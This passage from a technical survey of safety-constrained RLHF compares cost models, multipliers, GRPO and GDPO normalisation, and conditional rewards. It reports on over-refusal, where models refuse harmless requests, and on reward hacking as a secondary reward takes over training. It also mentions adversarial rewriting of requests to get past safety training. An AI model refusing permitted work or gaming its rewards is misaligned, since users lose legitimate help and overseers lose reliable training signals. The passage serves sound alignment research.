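| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

For Llama, Safe RLHF brought the average cost score well below zero, but nearly a quarter of the answers still scored above zero. RePO reduced that share to less than a tenth without lowering the helpfulness score.

GPT-4 rated every method much less favourably than the cost model did, and judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. The two rated answers to different sets of prompts, so the gap doesn't measure the cost model's error. But the cost model also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4 is the more independent judge.

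Later work has tried limits between these two. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

### High-confidence limits

To catch models that meet the limit only on their training prompts, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test on prompts that they set aside beforehand. For m such prompts, the test computes an upper bound on the average cost,

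average + t × s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t depends on the required confidence. At 90 percent confidence, t is about 1.28. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model, and the developer has to decide what to do next.

Suppose the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 8 and the limit is zero. The model passes with 4,000 test prompts, because the upper bound on its average cost is −0.04, but fails with 1,000, because the bound rises to 0.12. To make a pass more likely, training uses a stricter limit that also adds a multiple of the standard deviation.

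In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, the maximum the chosen confidence level allows, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4 percent of the time. But all 30 models passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model under five limits, from 0 down to −12. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to Safe RLHF's by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and by 46 to 29 for harmlessness. A more cautious limit therefore didn't make the model less helpful in this comparison.

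The guarantee still covers only the average cost. If half of a model's answers have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 5, the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound on its average cost is about −2.35, so the model passes easily. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when users rephrase requests to evade detection.

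A further problem is that they trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the term Safe RLHF adds for safe and unsafe labels. Adding 5 to every score would fit the rankings equally well, so their training doesn't set the boundary between safe and unsafe answers at a cost of zero. The test can establish with high confidence that the average score is below zero, but it is unclear what that implies about safety.

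### When the cost model is wrong

Even with the extra term, the third-round cost model in Safe RLHF correctly classified only 85.9 percent of test answers as safe or unsafe. The rest received costs with the wrong sign. Other projects inherit such errors when they reuse the released cost models. Peng and colleagues reused them for RePO, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes its harm signal from one.

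Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give examples of errors by Safe RLHF's cost model. When a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and the reply suggests calling a locksmith or waiting, the model scores the reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also gives 0.70 to a reply that refuses to help someone get into government databases and calls the methods dangerous and unethical. They conclude that the scores depend more on alarming words than on meaning.

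They also argue that rankings make such errors inevitable. Even when both answers are safe, ranking them raises the cost of the less safe one. Five answers produce ten pairwise rankings but only five labels, so they expect the rankings to outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero.

That count doesn't match the formula Dai and colleagues published, which includes both labels in every pair, so ten pairs contribute twenty label terms. With that weighting, if each score could be set independently, five safe answers would all score below zero. The argument applies only if training counts each label once. A real network can still misclassify answers because it scores them all with the same parameters.

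Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model directly on labels, and its outputs match human judgements about 92 percent of the time. They also replace the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. Human evaluators preferred their model's answers in about 60 percent of comparisons. Because they changed both the cost model and the penalty, the comparisons don't show which change helped.

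Their labels could create another problem because they mark any information that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's intention. A chatbot trained on these labels may learn to refuse the novelist in their example if a realistic answer would require real information about locks.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) examines how a biased harm score affects the multiplier. If 8 percent of answers are harmful and the limit is 5 percent, but the scorer reports 3 percent, the multiplier falls even though harm is above the limit. The paper corrects the scores with a set of labelled answers. It also fixes a fault in GRPO, where rescaling the rewards within each group of replies cancels the multiplier's effect. On new prompts, harm was 4.8 percent, compared with 8.9 percent under standard GRPO, and it was lower in every repetition. The same language model labelled the answers for both the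 correction and the final evaluation, so the result may partly reflect agreement with that model.

### Refusal as a corner policy

A model that refused every request would have a safe-answer rate near 100 percent if the cost model classified refusals as safe. In practice, safety training usually produces a partial version of this policy, in which the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Researchers call this *over-refusal*.

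Limiting the average harm score can make over-refusal worse. Suppose an ordinary safe answer scores −2, a refusal −10 and a harmful answer 5. Offsetting two harmful answers takes five ordinary safe answers but only one refusal. A model can therefore meet the limit by refusing some harmless requests while still answering some harmful ones. Peng and colleagues describe this as a possible result of safety compensation. Limiting the score of every answer removes the credit for extra refusals, but it doesn't stop the model from refusing whenever it is uncertain.

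A more direct remedy is to reward the model for answering harmless requests. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to rewrite requests to get past safety training, and a second model to respond. Half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless. The second model's reward has one part for safety and one for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1 point, the totals are as follows.

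| Request | Response | Safety part | Refusal part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Refusing everything would earn the maximum of 1 point per request with only the safety part, but an average of 1 point out of a possible 2 with both parts. This weighted sum with fixed weights makes universal refusal unattractive without a harm limit. Its drawback, shown in the fourth row, is that a reply to a dangerous request loses the refusal point if it suggests a safe alternative without refusing.

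Wen and colleagues report that their method improves resistance to attacks while preserving helpfulness. They also prove that every response is safe if both models reach the best possible strategies. The proof assumes that a safe reply, such as a refusal, is always available, so it does not rule out over-refusal.

### Opposing rewards within one answer

Some chatbots write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which should in principle help them distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that sounds similar. Kim and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* by giving 1,000 harmful prompts to four models. The models rarely considered a harmful interpretation in their reasoning, and when they did, their final answers tended to be more harmful. Kim and Kumar conclude that the reasoning often just justifies a decision the model has already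 reached.

To fix this, they reward harmful content in the reasoning and safety in the final answer. They cap the reward for harmful reasoning at 0.3 so that the model has no incentive to make its reasoning more harmful than that. They also train on harmless requests, where they reward helpfulness, because a model trained only on harmful requests could learn to refuse everything.

The first attempt added the reward for the reasoning to the reward for the answer and applied the total to the whole response. The reasoning became far more harmful than necessary, even for harmless requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. One problem with using a total is that different responses can get the same score. A response with 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.7 for its answer gets 1.0, and so does a response with 0 and 1.0. The model can't learn from these totals to combine the first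 response's reasoning with the second's answer.

Applying each reward only to its own part of the response made training stable. Separate critics had a similar advantage over a single critic at Kuaishou. Kim and Kumar report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusal among open models of its size and performed about as well as an earlier 7-billion-parameter safety-trained model. The method leaves harmful material in the reasoning, so a chatbot that shows users its reasoning would need another safeguard.

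### Learned multipliers and well-tuned weights

The two older comparisons, by Dai and colleagues and by Moskovitz and colleagues, most clearly favour learned multipliers. However, Dai and colleagues tried few weights in the range that mattered, and Moskovitz and colleagues used a small model without human ratings. Newer work doesn't clearly favour learned multipliers over well-tuned fixed weights. RePO beat Safe RLHF with a penalty that can only rise, and Pandit and colleagues beat it with a fixed penalty on excess cost and a new cost model. The main comparison in *Safety as a Budget* is with standard GRPO, which has no safety limit, so it doesn't show how a tuned penalty would have done.

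*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a reason to expect trouble with fixed weights. In its experiments with GRPO, changing the weights affected when a secondary reward took over training, but not whether it did. In a simplified mathematical model, the resulting policy was usually one-sided. At one setting, it was mixed only when the secondary reward's weight was between 0.78 and 1 times the main one's. The suitable range also varied between prompts, so no single weight worked for all of them. A single learned multiplier has the same limitation, because it also applies one weight to all prompts at any given time.

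In theory, a fixed weight should match a learned multiplier here. Moskovitz and colleagues cite Szepesvári's argument that training can fail even with the weights fixed at their best values, but a KL penalty removes that difficulty, as it did in the two-post feed. Their own method mainly optimizes for closeness to the original model, so the same reasoning applies. A more plausible explanation for their result is that the best weight changes as the model improves, and a learned multiplier can follow it. They could test this by fixing the weights at their method's final values and retraining from the start.

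## Putting each reward on the same scale

Engagement and harm signals come in different units and at very different frequencies, so designers often rescale them before adding them. The simplest way is to divide each signal by a constant, such as its average in last month's logs. Dividing engagement by a and harm by b gives

E/a − w(H/b) = (1/a) × [E − (wa/b)H].

Dividing engagement by a constant a and harm by a constant b only multiplies every policy's score by 1/a and changes the penalty weight from w to wa/b. The factor 1/a doesn't affect which policy is best, though it does change the relative strength of any KL penalty. In a two-post feed that is half provocative and half calm, average engagement is 8 and average harm is 0.6. Dividing by these averages and setting w = 1 is the same as using a raw weight of 8/0.6, or about 13.3, which makes the best feed all calm.

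Fixed scaling can still make weights easier to interpret. For example, X's published weight for reports combines a report's severity with its rarity, and fixed scaling would separate the two.

### Standardising the two-post feed

*Standardising* a signal means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. In the half-and-half feed, engagement has a standard deviation of 2, so a provocative post scores (10 − 8)/2 = 1 and a calm post scores −1. Harm has a standard deviation of 0.4, so a provocative post scores (1.0 − 0.6)/0.4 = 1 and a calm post again scores −1. Each post has the same score z on both signals, and the weighted sum is

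z − wz = (1 − w)z.

The best feed is all provocative for any w below 1 and all calm for any w above 1. At w = 1, every post scores zero, so training gets no signal.

The result is the same for any other mix of the two posts, because the standard deviation of engagement is always five times that of harm. Equal weights on the standardised signals, which look like the most neutral choice, therefore correspond to a raw weight of 5. This is the switching point of the original feed, the only weight at which the two posts get the same reward.

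Standardising works better with the mild teasing post, which has engagement 9 and harm 0.5. If all three kinds of post are equally common, the standard deviations are about 1.70 for engagement and 0.33 for harm, so equal weights correspond to a raw weight of 5.15. An all-teasing feed is best for raw weights between 2 and 10, so 5.15 is well inside the range. If the teasing post has engagement of only 7, the raw weight is again 5.15, but an all-calm feed is best. Standardising can give a reasonable weight when one exists, but it can't change the shape of the trade-off curve.

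*Adaptive normalisation* recalculates the averages and spreads during training, so the raw weight changes with the policy. In the feed with good teasing posts, if provocative posts disappear, equal weights then correspond to a raw weight of 10, at which teasing and calm posts tie.

### How GRPO and GDPO score a group of answers

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares a group of a model's answers to the same prompt, uses adaptive normalisation. When there are several rewards, it usually adds them up for each answer, then standardises the totals within the group to get each answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

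Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this procedure loses information. Their example has two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, so an answer's total is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Scores under GDPO, before its last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
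| Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GRPO gives an answer that earns both rewards the same advantage as an answer that earns one, as long as the other answer earns nothing. GDPO, which the researchers at NVIDIA published in January 2026, changes the order of the steps:

1. Standardise each reward separately within the group.
2. Multiply the standardised rewards by their weights and add them.
3. Standardise the sums across the whole batch of prompts.

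The third step keeps the advantages from growing as designers add rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

Standardising each reward separately doesn't help when two rewards are exactly opposed. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, whose first rewards are 1, 1, 0 and second rewards are 0, 0, 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the standardised rewards are equal and opposite, so they cancel, as engagement and harm do in the two-post feed at w = 1. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that separate normalisation does not, in general, treat answers with equal sums alike, which allows exceptions such as this one.

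The idea predates GDPO. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescaled each reward by its variance after finding that GRPO could improve one objective at the expense of the others.

### Results on accuracy, format and length

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the right format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 30.2 percent accuracy and 76.3 percent correct formatting, while GDPO averaged 32.8 percent and 80.7 percent. When they ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3 percent, but none of the answers had the right format.

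The second task was mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy: before training, GRPO, GDPO | Answers over the length limit: before training, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
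| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, though all three models were still less accurate on AIME than before training. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in only ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, although the paper states that it consistently outperforms GRPO.

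A third task, writing computer programs, added a reward for code that runs without errors. With all three rewards, GDPO solved about as many problems as GRPO and produced fewer errors and fewer long answers.

None of these tasks measures engagement or harm, but accuracy and length do conflict, so the results are relevant to trade-offs in general. However, a program can check every answer for format and length, and violations are common enough to learn from, whereas reports in a feed are rare and unreliable.

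### Paying one reward only after another

In the mathematics task, keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. With the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

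Liu and colleagues then used a *conditional reward*, which rewards a short answer only if it is correct. Under GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the untrained model's 55.4 percent, while the share of long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, and the share of long answers rose from 2.1 to 29.2 percent. The conditional reward also made the effect of changing the length weight more predictable.

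A conditional reward works like a constraint on each reply. In the invented replies to the weak business plan, flattery had 0.4 penalty units, candour 0.1 and evasion none. If the designer rewards approval only when a reply has at most 0.2 penalty units, flattery scores 0, candour 0.7 and evasion 0.4. The candid reply scores highest without any penalty weight. A designer worried about evasion could reverse the condition and reward harmlessness only when a reply reaches some minimum approval.

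This kind of condition is stricter than a limit on average harm. In the two-post feed, a threshold of 0.4 would leave only calm posts, as a limit on each post did.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a related method for harmless prompts. Its reward includes the lowest of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so a very safe but useless refusal can't score well. The scores need a common scale because if safety ran from 0 to 1 and usefulness from 0 to 10, safety would usually be the lowest score and usefulness would hardly count.

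### When harm is rare

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the model writes a group of eight answers for each prompt. The chance that a group contains no harmful answer is 0.999⁸, or about 99.2 percent. With a yes-or-no harm signal, all eight answers in such a group get the same harm score, so the group provides no information about harm. In a batch of 512 prompts, only about four groups would contain a harmful answer.

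When a group contains one harmful answer, its standardised harm score is √7, or about 2.65, and the others score −0.38. (Liu and colleagues' example uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which would give 2.47.) The score doesn't depend on how severe the harm is. If a rude reply counts as 1 unit of harm and a death threat as 100, each scores 2.65 when it is the only harmful answer in its group.

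The penalty weight can also have no effect. If all eight answers have the same approval and one has a penalty of w, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 whether w is 0.1 or 10. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) documents this problem in agents that earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt at a task failed, the bonus could supply most of the variation within a group, and standardising cancelled its weight. Training collapsed at all three weights tested, which spanned a tenfold range. GDPO preserves the weight relative to the other rewards but loses severity in the same way.

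Standardising a classifier's graded score creates the opposite problem, making tiny differences look large. If seven harmless answers score 0.010 and the eighth scores 0.011, the eighth gets a standardised score of 2.65, the same as a death threat would get in its place. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same effect with a small penalty for longer reasoning: when all the answers in a group were correct, standardising turned tiny differences in length into full-sized advantages. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that updates standardised this way get noisier as the spread of rewards in a group shrinks.

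Several remedies exist, each with a cost:

- *Learning When to Think* subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the spread. This preserves severity and keeps small differences small, but the designer again has to choose a penalty weight large enough for rare harm to count. The same change left Liu and colleagues' tool-calling model with no correctly formatted answers.
- *TRiMS* (2026) divides by the spread across the whole batch, to keep groups with a single correct answer from dominating training. For harm that is rare everywhere, this would backfire. The batch's standard deviation would be about 0.032, so a single harmful answer would score about 28 instead of 2.65.
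- Developers can train on prompts that are more likely to produce harm, as Dai and colleagues did. More groups then contain a harmful answer, but the average harm in training no longer matches the average in use.

Graded scores can still be better than yes-or-no labels. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), using a safety judge's probability estimates as a reward reduced successful attacks on a Llama model to 4.0 and 15.3 percent on the HarmBench test, and converting them to yes or no weakened the effect. However, all 15 saved versions of the Llama model lost to the original in a test of general helpfulness. Adding a helpfulness reward reversed this for Llama but not for a Qwen model. Harm was far more common in these tests than one answer in 1,000.

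### Preferences that don't depend on scale

Another approach limits how far each objective can move the policy. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, call their version MO-MPO. The designer gives each objective an allowance ε, and the method works out the best policy for that objective alone whose KL divergence from the current policy is at most ε. For objective k, that policy chooses action a with probability proportional to

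(current probability of a) × exp(Qₖ(a)/ηₖ),

where Qₖ is the expected return and the method adjusts ηₖ to fit the allowance. If someone multiplies the reward by 20, ηₖ also becomes 20 times larger and the policy stays the same. The method then fits one new policy to the separate ones and repeats the process.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared a weighted sum with MO-MPO on a choice among three actions with two rewards. After they multiplied the first reward by 20, the weighted sum chose the best action for that reward even when its weight was 0.1 and the second reward's was 0.9. MO-MPO's choices did not change. They also trained a simulated robot hand to press a block or turn a dial, with a "pain" penalty for hitting objects at high speed. Under both methods, the hand never moved if the preference for avoiding pain was strong enough, but MO-MPO found more policies that did the task with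 little pain. When they made the energy penalty for a simulated runner ten times larger, only MO-MPO still produced policies that ran well.

In the two-post feed, equal allowances lead to p = 0.5. At any higher share of provocative posts, the harm objective can move the policy further than the engagement objective for the same ε, and at any lower share the reverse is true. An allowance of 0.01 for engagement and about 0.0112 for harm gives p = 0.25. MO-MPO can therefore settle on a mixture that no fixed weight makes the unique optimum, but the designer has to find the right allowances by trial and error.

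The feed would also stay at p = 0.5 if provocative posts became a hundred times more harmful, because the method uses only the fact that they are worse than calm ones, not how much worse. Ignoring the size of the difference is useful when the units of harm are arbitrary, but dangerous when they measure injury.

A later method, DiME, combines the separate policies using the designer's preferences as weights. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues tested it in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) on a trade-off curve that sags between its ends, like the one in the cosine problem. The weighted sum found only the two ends, whereas DiME found solutions along the whole curve. DiME is independent of the rewards' scale only if the step for each objective is also independent of scale, which is the case when ηₖ adjusts to a fixed allowance.

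*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, which uses only the reward ranking of the answers in a group. The reasoning is that reward models are trained on comparisons, so the sizes of their scores may mean little. With a harm signal, however, a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one can then receive the same rank.

### Later tests of GDPO

Independent results for GDPO are mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026) supports it in a mathematics experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the researchers normalised each reward separately, accuracy stayed near its peak (73.0 percent on one benchmark), but when they added the rewards before normalising, it peaked early and then drifted down.

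Verma, in *What Broke & Why* (2026), reports four failed runs with variants of GDPO. The first normalised five rewards separately, and he concludes that the minor ones diluted the signal for correctness. None of the four beat a simpler method with a single combined reward, but one ran out of memory, so not every failure is evidence about normalisation. He advises giving the minor rewards only when an answer is correct, which is the conditional reward that Liu and colleagues recommend.

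Safety rewards can also be diluted. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) uses GDPO as a baseline for training agents that act as caregivers, with safety as one of five rewards. The paper notes that normalising gives a rare safety violation a large score, but it lists treating safety equally with the other rewards as a weakness. Modest gains on the other four could outweigh one violation.

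Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, object that GDPO still adds opposing scores, which can cancel. They propose two filters. The stricter one discards any answer that is above average on one reward and below average on another. The looser one discards an answer only if adding its scores cancels too much of the signal. They report better results than GRPO and GDPO on tool calling and on a test of helpfulness against safety. The stricter filter would discard every post in the two-post feed, because each is good on one measure and bad on the other. Filtering may help when some answers are good on both measures, but it doesn't determine how to trade one against the other.

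Normalisation can also be combined with a harm limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, learn a multiplier for each limit, using the normalised multipliers of Roy and colleagues. They show that if GRPO adds the rewards and costs before standardising, the effective weight on a cost is

multiplier × (spread of that cost) / (spread of the sum).

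Changing one multiplier changes the spread of the sum and therefore the effective weight on every other part. Suppose the reward has a spread of 2 and a rare cost has a spread of 0.1. If the two are uncorrelated and both have a multiplier of 0.5, the effective weight is about 1 on the reward and 0.05 on the cost. Standardising each part first keeps both weights at 0.5.

Their method still compares the unnormalised rate of violations with the limit, so a limit of 1 percent keeps its ordinary meaning. They tested it in simulated driving, mathematics and a grid world with limits of 1 percent on stepping in lava and on running low on battery. They report that standardising first made training more stable and kept the agents closer to their limits. They acknowledge that the normalised update no longer follows the original Lagrangian objective exactly. The spreads differ from prompt to prompt,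 so the amount of reward that offsets a given cost also differs, and a policy can meet its limit without earning the highest reward possible under it.
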